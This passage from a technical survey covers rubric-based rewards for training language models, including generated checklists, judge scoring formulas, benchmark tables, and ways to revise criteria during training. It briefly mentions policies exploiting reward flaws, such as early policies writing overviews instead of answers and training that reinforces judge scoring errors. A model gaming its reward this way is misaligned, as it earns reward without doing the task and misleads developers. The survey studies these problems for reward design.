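A judge that gives one overall score can work out what a criterion means from the word "pitfall", but a formula can't. About one criterion in seven is a pitfall, so this could partly explain why the weighted sum does worse. Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls, which left the score at 37.2% in the later version of their paper, but they tried this only with the single overall score, where the wording matters least.

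Weng and colleagues use a sum and an overall score together. A judge marks each criterion "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and the weighted average is s_r. Separately, it rates the whole answer from 0 to 10 without seeing the rubric, which gives s_g after division by 10. If the prompt contains requirements that a program can check, s_c is the share of checks that the answer passes. The reward is

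$$R=\begin{cases}\dfrac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha} & \text{if there are program checks}\\[8pt] \dfrac{s_r+\alpha s_g}{1+\alpha} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In training, α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps. The reasoning is that early answers differ widely in overall quality, while later ones differ mainly in details that the rubric and programs can detect.

For example, a prompt might ask for a farewell speech of at most 200 words. One speech is moving but too long, with s_r = 0.8, s_g = 0.9 and s_c = 0. A second is plainer but within the limit, with s_r = 0.7, s_g = 0.7 and s_c = 1. The second scores higher overall, by 0.80 to 0.57 at the start of training and by 0.85 to 0.40 at the end, as α falls and the length limit counts for more.

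Tests on RewardBench 2 show how much the parts depend on the judge.

| What the judge's score includes | Stronger judge (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) | Weaker judge (Qwen3-30B-A3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score alone | 80.0 | 66.3 |
| Rubric alone | 77.0 | 72.2 |
| Rubric and overall score | 84.7 | 76.5 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 85.1 | 78.1 |

The rubric alone helped the weaker judge, but the stronger judge did worse with it than when rating each answer directly, presumably because a strong judge detects faults that the generated criteria leave out. The combination worked better than either part alone for both judges.

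In training, the rubric improved writing more than the overall score did. Weng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with the stronger judge and changed only the reward. On WritingBench, a test of writing, the policy's result rose from 50.4 to 53.2 with the overall score as the reward and to 57.9 with the rubric. Using both gave 58.4, and adding programs gave 59.3. On IFEval, which tests instructions that software can check, the rubric and the overall score each gave about 65, and all three together gave 69.2.

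Programs also made the rewards steadier. The researchers took 100 prompts with checkable requirements and had the judge score the same 16 answers to each prompt ten times. An answer's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time without programs and 11.8% of the time with them. The top-ranked answer met every checkable requirement 69.5% of the time with programs, up from 48.0% without them.

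### Finding likely failures without a reference

Most everyday requests come without a reference answer, and rubrics are worse without one. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on HealthBench conversations outside their test set. The policy scored 35.9% when o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers and 32.4% when it wrote them without. Across six generators working without references, scores ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%, so a reference answer made slightly more difference than switching from the worst generator to the best.

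Viswanathan and colleagues instead give the generator imperfect answers, because they treat a requirement as anything whose absence makes an answer fail. Four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer the instruction. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then writes a checklist of weighted yes-or-no questions covering the ways such answers could fail.

The researchers compared these checklists with ones that the same model wrote directly from the instruction alone. In their own blind review of 50 instructions, they preferred the failure-based checklist 56% of the time and the direct one 38%. The two kinds differed most in the share of questions that tested only one thing, which was 90% for the failure-based checklists and 68% for the direct ones.

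Early policies learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added one question to every checklist, about whether the answer addresses the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone. They gave this question the maximum weight of 100.

The judge rates an answer 25 times on each question, from 0 to 100, and the software averages the ratings. If a program can check a question exactly, its result of 0 or 100 counts for half of that question's score. The answer's total score is the average over all questions, weighted by importance.

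One request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. The policy gave one correct translation and one jumble of Spanish and other languages. A judge without a checklist scored both answers 100, and the checking program passed both. With the checklist, the judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

The policy wrote two answers to each of 130,000 instructions from real chats. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any one question and labeled the answer with the higher total score as better. This filter can keep doubtful pairs. If one answer is much better on one question and much worse on another with the same weight, the pair passes even though the total scores are nearly equal.

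They trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one and needs no new answers during training. The table compares checklists with other ways of choosing the better answer. IFEval and FollowBench measure how often the policy follows every instruction in a prompt, and InFoBench measures the share of requirements it meets. Arena-Hard (adjusted for style) and AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) measure how often it beats another model in general conversation.

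| How the better answer was chosen | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| UltraFeedback's four attributes | 69.1 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
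| Checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Checklists were the only method that didn't lower any of these scores, though they raised IFEval by just 0.1 points. They did best on the three tests of following instructions, but the Skywork reward model did better on general conversation.

The comparison with UltraFeedback's fixed attributes is the most direct test of whether criteria should vary by prompt, because the same 72-billion-parameter model judged both. Checklists scored 0.5 to 4.1 points higher on four tests and 1.6 points lower on AlpacaEval. Their lead on FollowBench may be larger than reported. The fixed attributes' reported average over five difficulty levels is 72.6, but the printed scores for those levels average 70.1, and three of them are identical to the plain judge's. Each checklist score was also an average of 25 ratings, which reduces noise, but this can't fully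 explain the checklists' lead, because the judge without a checklist also averaged 25 ratings and did poorly.

The way the generator produces its checklist questions also affects the results. When trained with checklists written from the instruction alone, the policy scored 69.5 on IFEval, below its score before training, and 72.8 on FollowBench.

The checklist scores identified the better of two answers less often than Skywork's scores did (80.7% against 89.9% on the hard chat questions in RewardBench). As in Weng and colleagues' tests, the reward that ranked ready-made answers best was not always the best one for training. A training reward has to distinguish between the policy's own attempts, which may differ from each other in other ways than the preselected answers in a benchmark do.

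Scoring all the pairs took about 92 hours on eight high-end graphics cards. Using five ratings per question instead of 25 cut the time to 40 hours and kept much of the gain, although results on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Writing principles while judging

DeepSeek-GRM writes its criteria, which Liu and colleagues call principles, after it receives the answers. It then writes a critique of each answer and gives it a score from 1 to 10.

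Principles don't always improve a verdict. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with its own. When Liu and colleagues kept only the GPT-4o principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. For the weaker Gemma-2-27B, the three figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%. The filter used the known answers to the same questions, so the experiment shows that good principles exist but not that a model can recognize them in advance.

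Liu and colleagues trained a Gemma model in two stages to write better criteria. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate sampled judgments. The researchers discarded judgments that picked the wrong answer, as well as questions that the sampling model always got right. They also collected some judgments by revealing the best answer beforehand, but this sometimes led to shortcuts in the critique.

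The second stage was GRPO, with the judge itself as the policy. If S_i is the score that it gives answer i and b is the answer known to be best, its reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } S_b>S_i \text{ for every other answer } i\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the second of three answers is the best. The judge gets a reward of +1 for scores of 6, 8 and 7, but −1 for scores of 7, 8 and 8, because the best answer must score higher than both of the others. If there is only one answer, the judge has to give exactly the known score. As with RM-R1, the reward depends only on the verdict, so training can also reinforce a vague principle that didn't influence the verdict.

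The principles seem to help after this training. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% over four sets of comparisons, while a version without principles averaged 67.5%. But DeepSeek-GRM scored only 59.8% on questions with verifiable answers, and an ordinary reward model built from the same base model and compatible data scored 66.7%, so developers have better options than principles for those questions.

Sampling produces different principles each time, so scores from repeated judgments can also be combined by voting. Adding up 32 sets of scores gives each answer a total between 32 and 320, which leaves fewer ties than a scale from 1 to 10 and reflects more points of view. Voting raised the average to 71.0%. Using a second reward model to pick the more trustworthy half of the judgments raised it to 72.8%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. Both methods required 32 times as many judgments as scoring once.

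Liu and colleagues left policy training with DeepSeek-GRM to future work. In GRPO, the judge would need to evaluate each group of answers in a single call, since separate calls could produce different principles for different answers.

### Dimensions for an agent's task

Ding's AdaRubric scores each step of an agent's attempt separately, because an attempt may take many steps and any one dimension of the rubric may concern only a few of them. (It is unrelated to AdaptRubric, a reward for phone agents.) For a hotel booking, a model wrote a rubric with five dimensions: precise search (weight 0.25), complete forms (0.25), recovery from errors (0.20), checking the confirmation (0.20) and avoiding unnecessary actions (0.10). AdaRubric stores the rubric and reuses it for every attempt at that type of task. Ding reports that this cuts the cost of model calls by more than 95%.

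For each step k and dimension j, a judge gives a score s_{k,j} from 1 to 5 and a confidence c_{k,j} from 0 to 1, which is low if the step has little to do with the dimension. The paper prints this formula for the default average:

$$\bar s_j=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_{k,j}\,s_{k,j}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The weight w_k is somewhat larger for later steps. The formula contains a mistake, because the confidence c_{k,j} appears in the numerator but not in the denominator. An irrelevant step therefore adds nothing to the numerator but its full weight to the denominator. Suppose an agent books a room in eight equally weighted steps. Two steps fill in forms perfectly, so each has a score of 5 and a confidence of 1. The other six don't involve forms, so each has a confidence of 0. The printed formula gives the form-filling a score of 10/8, or 1.25 out of 5. Dividing by the sum of w_k c_{k,j} instead gives the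 correct score of 5.

The paper's appendix does divide by the confidence. Ding's experiments probably did too, since AdaRubric rejects any attempt that scores below 2.5 on any dimension, and the printed formula, without this division, would reject many good attempts. Ding reports keeping 61.5% of the training pairs.

This minimum prevents high scores on some dimensions from hiding a failure on another. If reasoning has a weight of 0.3, an attempt that scores 5 for search, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning has a weighted average of 3.8, which passes an overall threshold of 3.5. Ding offers a proof that no threshold on the average can rule out such cases, but the proof assumes that the other scores can rise without limit. On a scale that stops at 5, any threshold above 3.8 would reject this attempt. If the failed dimension had a weight of only 0.1, the threshold would have to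 be above 4.6, which would also reject most good attempts, so a separate minimum is more practical.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, AdaRubric's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings. GPT-4 without a rubric reached 0.64, and Prometheus, a judge model trained for scoring, reached 0.61. AdaRubric's correlation without the minimum was 0.74, which is a fairer comparison. The minimum rejects some attempts but doesn't change the scores of the rest, so the 0.79 may only mean that the remaining attempts were easier to rate.

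Ding also used the scores to choose pairs of attempts for DPO. The trained agent completed 27.8% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 21.0% when Prometheus chose the pairs and 12.3% before training. It is unclear how much of the lead over Prometheus came from the generated dimensions. Three of the paper's tables appear to include AdaRubric without the minimum, with success rates of 21.7%, 24.3% and 25.2%. If the lowest figure is right, the dimensions alone added only 0.7 percentage points to Prometheus's result, and filtering by the minimum added the other 6.1.

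Another comparison favors the dimensions more. With the same judge and a minimum score for each dimension, the success rate was 19.1% with a fixed general rubric and 22.4% with a template for each domain. Five experts also rated the generated rubrics 4.1 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.5 for rubrics written by experts and 1.6 for generic ones. The generated rubrics sometimes omitted specialized issues, such as limits on how often a program may call a website.

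### Correct criteria that don't separate answers

Even a rubric with no mistakes can be a poor reward. For a birthday poem, a model might generate criteria that require the text to be a poem, mention the birthday and be in the right language. A competent policy meets all three every time, so its answers all get the same reward and GRPO gets no learning signal from them.

Adding a few harder criteria solves only part of the problem. If all the answers meet eight of ten equally weighted criteria, their rubric scores can differ by at most 0.2. Standard GRPO rescales that difference, but in a mixed reward like that of Weng and colleagues, the rubric loses influence to the overall score, which may vary more between answers.

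*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tests generated criteria by rewriting an answer to pass or fail one rubric and measuring how its score on another rubric changes. If a generated rubric captures what experts care about, the answer's score on an expert rubric should change in the same direction. The generated rubrics were mediocre, with no significant difference between generators. Making an answer fail criteria it had met had a far larger effect than making it pass criteria it had failed. Since training pushes a policy to meet criteria it currently fails, generated rubrics may be better at detecting a decline than at guiding improvement.

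Generated criteria work better when they check specific facts. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) examines 5,633 generated criteria for 195 medical questions, each paired with a correct answer and one containing invented information. Criteria that checked a fact were 2.14 times as likely as the others to separate the two answers. This is consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, in which reference answers helped, since a reference gives the generator facts that its criteria can check. Small differences between answers are still hard to detect, however. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026), rubrics helped a judge tell a good medical answer from a nearly identical flawed one, but the good answer still won less than 40% of the time.

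A developer can also ask the generator for criteria that distinguish between good answers. Weng and colleagues tell the generator to write some criteria that catch invalid answers, some that test the main task, and some that distinguish between acceptable answers. Criteria of the last kind should test whether an element of the answer serves its purpose, because a criterion that only requires the element to be present is too easy to satisfy. This advice is sensible, but the researchers did not compare it with simpler instructions, and their rubrics alone ranked answers less accurately than the stronger judge's overall score.

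Giving the generator real answers provides better evidence of how they differ. The failure-based checklists use real answers, and other methods derive criteria from pairs in which the better answer is known. The instructions in *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) also exclude any criterion that applies equally to all the current answers.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* takes the opposite position and keeps requirements that every acceptable answer must meet, even if no pair of answers differs on them. This makes sense for training because the policy keeps changing. All 16 answers to a medical question may include a safety warning now, but a policy under pressure to be brief may later drop it. If one answer in 16 fails that criterion and the group is otherwise equal, its advantage is −3.9, which strongly corrects the policy as soon as the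 failure appears. Deleting the criterion would save some judging but remove this correction.

Sometimes the answers really are equally good. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a role-play rubric whose redesign widened the gap between two models by about 15%, after adjusting for a longer scale. In another test, the models didn't differ in the behavior, and new dimensions could not create a difference. If the answers in a GRPO group are equally good, equal rewards are correct, and a developer who keeps adding criteria until the scores differ will train the policy on noise.

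## Criteria learned from preferences and revised during training

People usually have a reason for preferring one answer to another, and a language model can try to identify that reason and write it down as a criterion. A recorded preference is evidence that the two answers differ in quality, and a model that writes criteria from the prompt alone lacks this evidence. Developers already have plenty of this data because they collect preferences to train reward models.

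### From a pair of answers to a rubric

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, turned public preference data into rubrics for about 35,700 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini read each prompt with its preferred and rejected answers and followed three steps:

1. Extract the prompt's explicit requirements, which become hard rules.
2. List the specific differences that make the preferred answer better.
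3. Restate each difference as a general principle, without names, numbers or facts from the example.

One prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you," and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." Liu and colleagues show the resulting rubric, which has one hard rule and two principles:

- Rewrite the sentence in its negative form (hard rule).
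- Preserve its meaning and intent while negating it (principle).
- Keep its grammatical structure and key components (principle).

Both answers are negative sentences, so the hard rule barely distinguishes them. The last principle does distinguish them, because the rejected answer omits "delighted". The other principle is hard to apply because negating a sentence changes its meaning.

A judge then compares the two answers using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the judge picks the rejected answer. Here it picks the preferred one, so they keep the rubric. If the data ranks more than two answers, the judge compares every pair and has to reproduce at least half of the preferences. The researchers also remove the pairs it gets wrong.

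This is a weak test of a rubric. The judge applies all the criteria together, so a vague criterion can be kept because a better one decided the verdict. A judge that guessed at random would pass half of the rubrics based on a single pair. With four ranked answers, which make six pairs, it would get at least three right 66% of the time. A judge that recognizes the better answer without help would pass almost any rubric. *CDRRM* (2026) uses the same kind of test, but it first profiles each answer separately and then writes criteria to explain the difference between them.

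The preferences often come from models. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, one of the main sources, and two reward models picked the best and worst answers to the science and medical prompts. The rubrics therefore partly reflect the preferences of earlier models, including any bias towards length or style.

Liu and colleagues used the data to train two Qwen models with 8 billion parameters each, together called Rubric-RM. The first writes a rubric from the prompt alone, so every answer to a prompt gets the same rubric. The second uses the rubric to compare two answers. Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% on ten sets of comparisons. The best earlier judge of similar size, a version of RM-R1, scored 61.7%, and an untrained Qwen model that wrote and applied its own rubrics scored 57.7%.

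The researchers credit the 12.4-point gain over the untrained model to contrasting answers and filtering rubrics, but they didn't test a version without the contrast or the filter. The training also taught small models to imitate stronger ones, which may explain some of the gain.

The ban on specific facts may also have a drawback, since *When Rubrics Fail* found that criteria that check facts are better at distinguishing between medical answers. *QUBRIC* (2026) instead tells its generator to put every detail the judge needs into the criterion. That seems better for a rubric that applies to only one prompt, provided the details are right. A small model that writes rubrics without seeing any answers might invent details, which is a reason for Rubric-RM to keep its rubrics general.

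### Compressing many criteria into a few dimensions

General criteria from different prompts often repeat each other, so a developer can merge them into one reusable list. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, Auto-Rubric, that does this without model training.

Auto-Rubric writes criteria for each preference pair and tests whether a judge using them picks the preferred answer. If the judge doesn't, a model revises the criteria, up to ten times. On the human-labeled HelpSteer3 data, revision raised the share of preferences that the criteria reproduced from 86.1% to 95.8%. Some of that increase may not reflect better criteria, because a model that keeps revising can eventually justify a mistaken label.

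The method then selects a varied subset. Another model turns each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software looks for the set R with the highest coding rate:

$$C(R)=\frac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}E^\top E\Big)$$

E contains one vector per criterion, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is 0.5. Suppose every vector has length 1. A single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion, whose vector is at right angles to the first, raises the rate to 1.10, while adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. Adding a copy of either criterion to the unrelated pair lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07. The software adds the criterion that raises the rate most and stops when the gains become too small.

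Xie and colleagues processed the pairs in batches of ten and stopped after 70 pairs, when they had about 60 criteria. A language model then grouped the criteria under five dimensions, each with several specific checks. The table shows how often each dimension favored one of two answers in the test data, how often that choice was right, and how much accuracy fell when the dimension was removed.

| Dimension | Favored one answer (%) | Right when it did (%) | Accuracy lost without it (points) |
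|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 91.9 | 62.8 | 4.4 |
| Compliance with requirements | 85.9 | 59.2 | 3.7 |
| Clarity and structure | 97.9 | 65.1 | 7.1 |
| Comprehensive, coherent coverage | 97.2 | 65.9 | 4.8 |
| Faithfulness to narrative and context | 71.9 | 68.2 | 3.7 |

Auto-Rubric thus produces the kind of list that other researchers wrote by hand. When Xie and colleagues used UltraFeedback instead, the dimensions included factual accuracy and following requirements, which closely match two of the four attributes that GPT-4 originally rated. This is a good sign that the method can recover the standards behind a set of preferences, though a model asked to name five general qualities of a good answer might well have listed the same ones.

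The five dimensions apply to every kind of request. The judge found a difference in narrative and context in 72% of pairs, so it must apply that dimension loosely. In one example, it used the dimension to favor an Indonesian recipe that specified sweet soy sauce. A developer could get a list of criteria for one task type by running Auto-Rubric only on pairs from that type. Xie and colleagues recommend something similar for specialized fields, where general chat data may miss important criteria.

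Auto-Rubric claims that a rubric learned from just 70 preference pairs can outperform Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained on 26 million. Over four benchmarks, a Qwen3-8B judge averaged 84.6% with the rubric, compared with 82.0% for the reward model. However, the same judge scored 81.8% without a rubric, nearly matching the reward model, so the rubric added only 2.8 points. Auto-Rubric also did not consistently beat ICAI, an earlier method that extracts principles from preferences. It was ahead by 2.7 points with a 32-billion-parameter judge and by 0.2 points with the 8-billion-parameter judge, but behind by 1 point with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

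The selection step seems useful, since choosing criteria at random instead lowered the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.3% to 79.1%. But the coding rate measures only how different the criteria are from each other. It does not account for how many pairs produced the same criterion, even though a reason that explains 40 preferences is more likely to matter than one that explains a single preference. An odd criterion can therefore be selected because no other criterion resembles it. A baseline in *SibylSense* (2026) instead prompts a model to look for differences that recur across many pairs.

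On general conversation, both Rubric-RM and Auto-Rubric produced better policies than the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues. In each case, the judge chose the better answers for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. The Arena-Hard scores adjust for style, and the AlpacaEval scores adjust for length.

| How the better answer was chosen | IFEval | InfoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
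| No training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Rubric-RM | 73.9 | 83.0 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
| Auto-Rubric | – | – | 57.0 | 42.2 |

Auto-Rubric's five shared dimensions did better on conversation than Rubric-RM's separate rubric for each prompt. This comparison doesn't establish whether shared or prompt-specific rubrics are better, because the two papers used different judges and training settings and took the other results from the checklist study.

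### Separating good answers from better ones

Comparing the best and worst available answers mostly reveals obvious faults. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a training reward mainly needs to be accurate among very good answers. Confusing terrible answers with mediocre ones does limited harm because the policy soon stops writing either, while confusing good answers with excellent ones affects every later step. Since a policy rarely writes excellent answers at first, the paper's method builds its rubrics from answers from other sources.

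*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses recursive rubric decomposition (RRD) for the same purpose. RRD splits criteria that are too easy to meet, removes bad ones, and targets four faults.

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | An essay on Greek science only has to mention some Greek thinker | Split the criterion into more specific ones |
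| Mixed dimensions | One criterion asks for the first US president and how many terms he served | Split it so that each part gets its own verdict |
| Wrong direction | A criterion rewards extra detail when the user wants a short answer | Remove criteria that favor a weaker model's answers |
| Redundancy | "Be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity" | Remove a criterion if existing ones cover at least 70% of its meaning |

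GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four answers to every prompt. A language model reads them and proposes criteria, 7.4 on average. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones. Filters then remove criteria that repeat or contradict others, and those that score an answer from Llama 3 8B above one from GPT-4o. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals, which leaves about 20 criteria on average. A final step adjusts the weights so that overlapping criteria don't count the same quality several times.

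Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on JudgeBench and PPE, with GPT-4o as the judge. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in subjects such as math and programming, and PPE has 10,200 human preferences from real chats.

| Criteria given to the judge | JudgeBench (%) | PPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
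| *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| RRD with equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| RRD with adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Criteria written from the prompt alone made the judge less accurate than chance on JudgeBench. Letting the generator read sample answers helped by far the most on that test, and splitting and filtering added another 3.2 points. On PPE, a judge using criteria written with sample answers still did no better than a judge without a rubric, and splitting and filtering added 6.5 points.

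Performance also depended strongly on which model wrote the sample answers. When GPT-4o wrote all of them, RRD with equal weights scored 57.4% on JudgeBench, less than 2 points above the judge without a rubric. With Gemini's answers alone, it scored 66.6%. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o benefits from samples with a different style of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Gemini got more of the answers right, so its samples worked like the reference answers in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. If so, the JudgeBench gains would depend heavily on having a stronger model to write the samples.

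RRD also helped in training. Shen and colleagues trained models on 4,000 prompts from real chats, using a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% before training. After training, it scored 79.2% with rubrics written once from sample answers, 81.3% with RRD and equal weights, and 82.8% with RRD and adjusted weights. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0%, 66.9%, 68.6% and 71.1% in the same order.

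But splitting criteria too finely can produce a rubric that favors responses the user didn't want. One user asks for a sales email that is as short as possible and focuses on the money the client will make. The first rubric has seven sensible criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on needless technical detail. The final rubric has 30, including requirements for an analogy, a case study, a free audit and a description of the technologies used, and only one concerns brevity. With equal weights, a three-sentence email that met six of the criteria would score 0.20, and a long pitch that met 24 would score 0.80.

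The email shows how the method can create differences that the user doesn't care about. Good short emails resemble each other, so they meet the same criteria, and RRD responds by adding more demanding ones. The filter for criteria that point in the wrong direction may not help, because GPT-4o's emails could easily contain more selling points than those of Llama 3 8B. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer, for example because it is shorter or more cautious, and they recommend switching off or replacing the filter in such cases. They also limit over-splitting by stopping after 15 rejections, but that didn't prevent the email's rubric. In another example, RRD added a criterion for creative storytelling to the rubric for a riddle about how many apples are left.

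### Revising criteria as the policy improves

A rubric that distinguishes between the policy's answers at the start of training may not do so later. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of meeting a criterion, there is a 19% chance that all 16 answers in a GRPO group get the same verdict on it. If each has a 99% chance, this rises to 85%. As the policy learns to meet a criterion, that criterion therefore contributes less to training, though the judge still has to check it.

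*DR Tulu* (2025) revises its rubrics while training a research assistant that searches the web and cites its evidence. It adds criteria based on the policy's recent answers and drops criteria that no longer distinguish between those answers. Suppose the policy writes 16 reports on a new drug. All of them cite a clinical trial, but only five mention how many patients left it early. A criterion about citing a trial would score them all the same, while one about patients leaving early would reward the five more careful reports.

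This approach suits research because the policy may find evidence that whoever wrote the original rubric didn't know about. But the policy's reports can also contain false claims, and if the rubric writer turns one into a criterion, training will reward other answers for repeating it. New factual criteria therefore need checking against the cited source before they affect the reward.

New criteria can also penalize faults that nobody anticipated. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) observes that initial rubrics mostly describe what a good answer should contain and include little about what it should avoid. Its method, OnlineRubrics, compares pairs of candidate answers during training and derives new criteria from the differences. In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two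 answers mention this and get full marks, but one adds a remark about the solubility of calcium carbonate, which the researchers consider unnecessary. Comparing the answers can reveal such padding before the policy learns to add more of it.

OpenRubrics learns from stored pairs of responses, usually written by other models, so its criteria reflect those models' faults. OnlineRubrics compares responses during training, so it can respond to habits that the policy develops along the way.

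Another option is to keep every criterion but change how much each one counts. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that fixed weights reflect a criterion's importance but not how well it distinguishes between the policy's current answers. They estimate how well it does this with a type of statistical model used to analyze exam questions. On hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, their method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO.

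### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turn

A developer can also improve the model that writes the rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) does this with Rubric-ARM, in which one model writes a rubric and another, the judge, uses it to compare two answers. The data contains only preferences, not correct rubrics. A wrong verdict could come from a bad rubric or from a judge that misapplied a good one.

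Training the rubric writer and the judge at the same time is unstable because each affects the other's results. Suppose the writer learns to produce short rubrics because the judge makes mistakes with long ones. If the judge meanwhile learns to handle long rubrics, the writer has adapted to a problem that no longer exists. Rubric-ARM therefore updates one model at a time while keeping the other fixed. Before this, it trains both models to imitate rubrics and judgments made from public datasets, much as in OpenRubrics.

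Alternation makes the learning more stable, but a writer trained with a single judge could still learn wording that works only for that judge. Developers can test for this by giving the rubrics to a different model. Xie and colleagues ran this test on Auto-Rubric and found that rubrics written by Qwen3-32B raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by about 7 points, so learned criteria can transfer between judges.

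### What differs and what matters

A preference pair is evidence of which answer is better, but it doesn't show why. If the preferred answer is more accurate, longer and more polite, a model can write a convincing criterion based on any of these qualities. Each criterion would reproduce the preference, so testing them on the same pair can't show which is right.

In the limewater example, a criterion against unnecessary information would favor the answer that contains an error. That answer omits the remark about solubility and wrongly states that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide; sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The omitted remark is arguably useful, since the milkiness disappears if the gas keeps bubbling and makes the water more acidic.

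Comparisons also miss qualities that the two answers share. If both answers to a medical question include an essential safety warning, the comparison gives no reason to add a criterion for it. *SibylSense* instructs the model to avoid criteria that both answers meet, while *QUBRIC* instructs its generator to treat content common to both answers as critical. *QUBRIC*'s approach would lead to a criterion for the warning, but two answers can also share a mistake or an irrelevant introduction.

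*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* avoids the problem by deriving criteria from the task. It keeps a criterion only if very different good answers could meet it and it would remain useful for answers not yet written. RRD's criterion that a sales email must contain an analogy would probably fail this test. But criteria derived from the task alone can miss faults that only real answers reveal, so the two approaches work best together. The task can supply the requirements every answer must meet, and comparisons can add the qualities that distinguish good answers from better ones.

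Better data also helps. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) has a model write a plausible alternative to a good answer that is worse in at least one important way. If the alternative differs in little else, the reason for preferring the original is much clearer. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) revises a rubric according to how well it predicts the comments that experts attach to particular passages. These comments contain the experts' reasons instead of just their choices.

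### Comparing rewards when the rubric changes

Changing the rubric between training steps doesn't interfere with GRPO, as long as the same version scores every answer in a group, but it makes the average reward misleading. Suppose a policy meets eight of ten equally weighted criteria, for a reward of 0.8. The developer then replaces five of the criteria the policy meets with five harder ones, and the policy meets only one of these. It now meets four of the ten, so its reward falls to 0.4, although its answers haven't changed.

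The same problem affects comparisons between training runs. Shen and colleagues report that RRD raised Qwen3-4B's reward by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for other rubrics. But they measured each method's increase with that method's own rubric. On a scale that ends at 1, a reward that starts at 0.25 can rise by 160%, to 0.65, while one that starts at 0.8 can rise by at most 25%. The benchmark scores are a fairer comparison and show a much smaller advantage for RRD.

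Developers who revise their rubrics therefore need a separate, unchanging measure, such as a set of prompts, criteria and judge instructions that they never use for training. They can also use the latest rubric to score answers from earlier versions of the policy. If they reuse old answers in training, they need to score them again, because an answer that scored 0.8 under the old rubric may be worse than one that scores 0.4 under the new one.

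A fixed test can also include criteria the developer has dropped, such as one requiring a safety warning, so the developer can restore any that the policy starts to fail.

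## Scoring each criterion and how training exploits scoring errors

A rubric can list the right criteria and still produce a bad reward if the judge applies them wrongly. Such mistakes only make a test result less accurate, but they do more harm in training because GRPO reinforces any answer that gets a high score, including one the judge scored highly by mistake.

### Turning one criterion into a number

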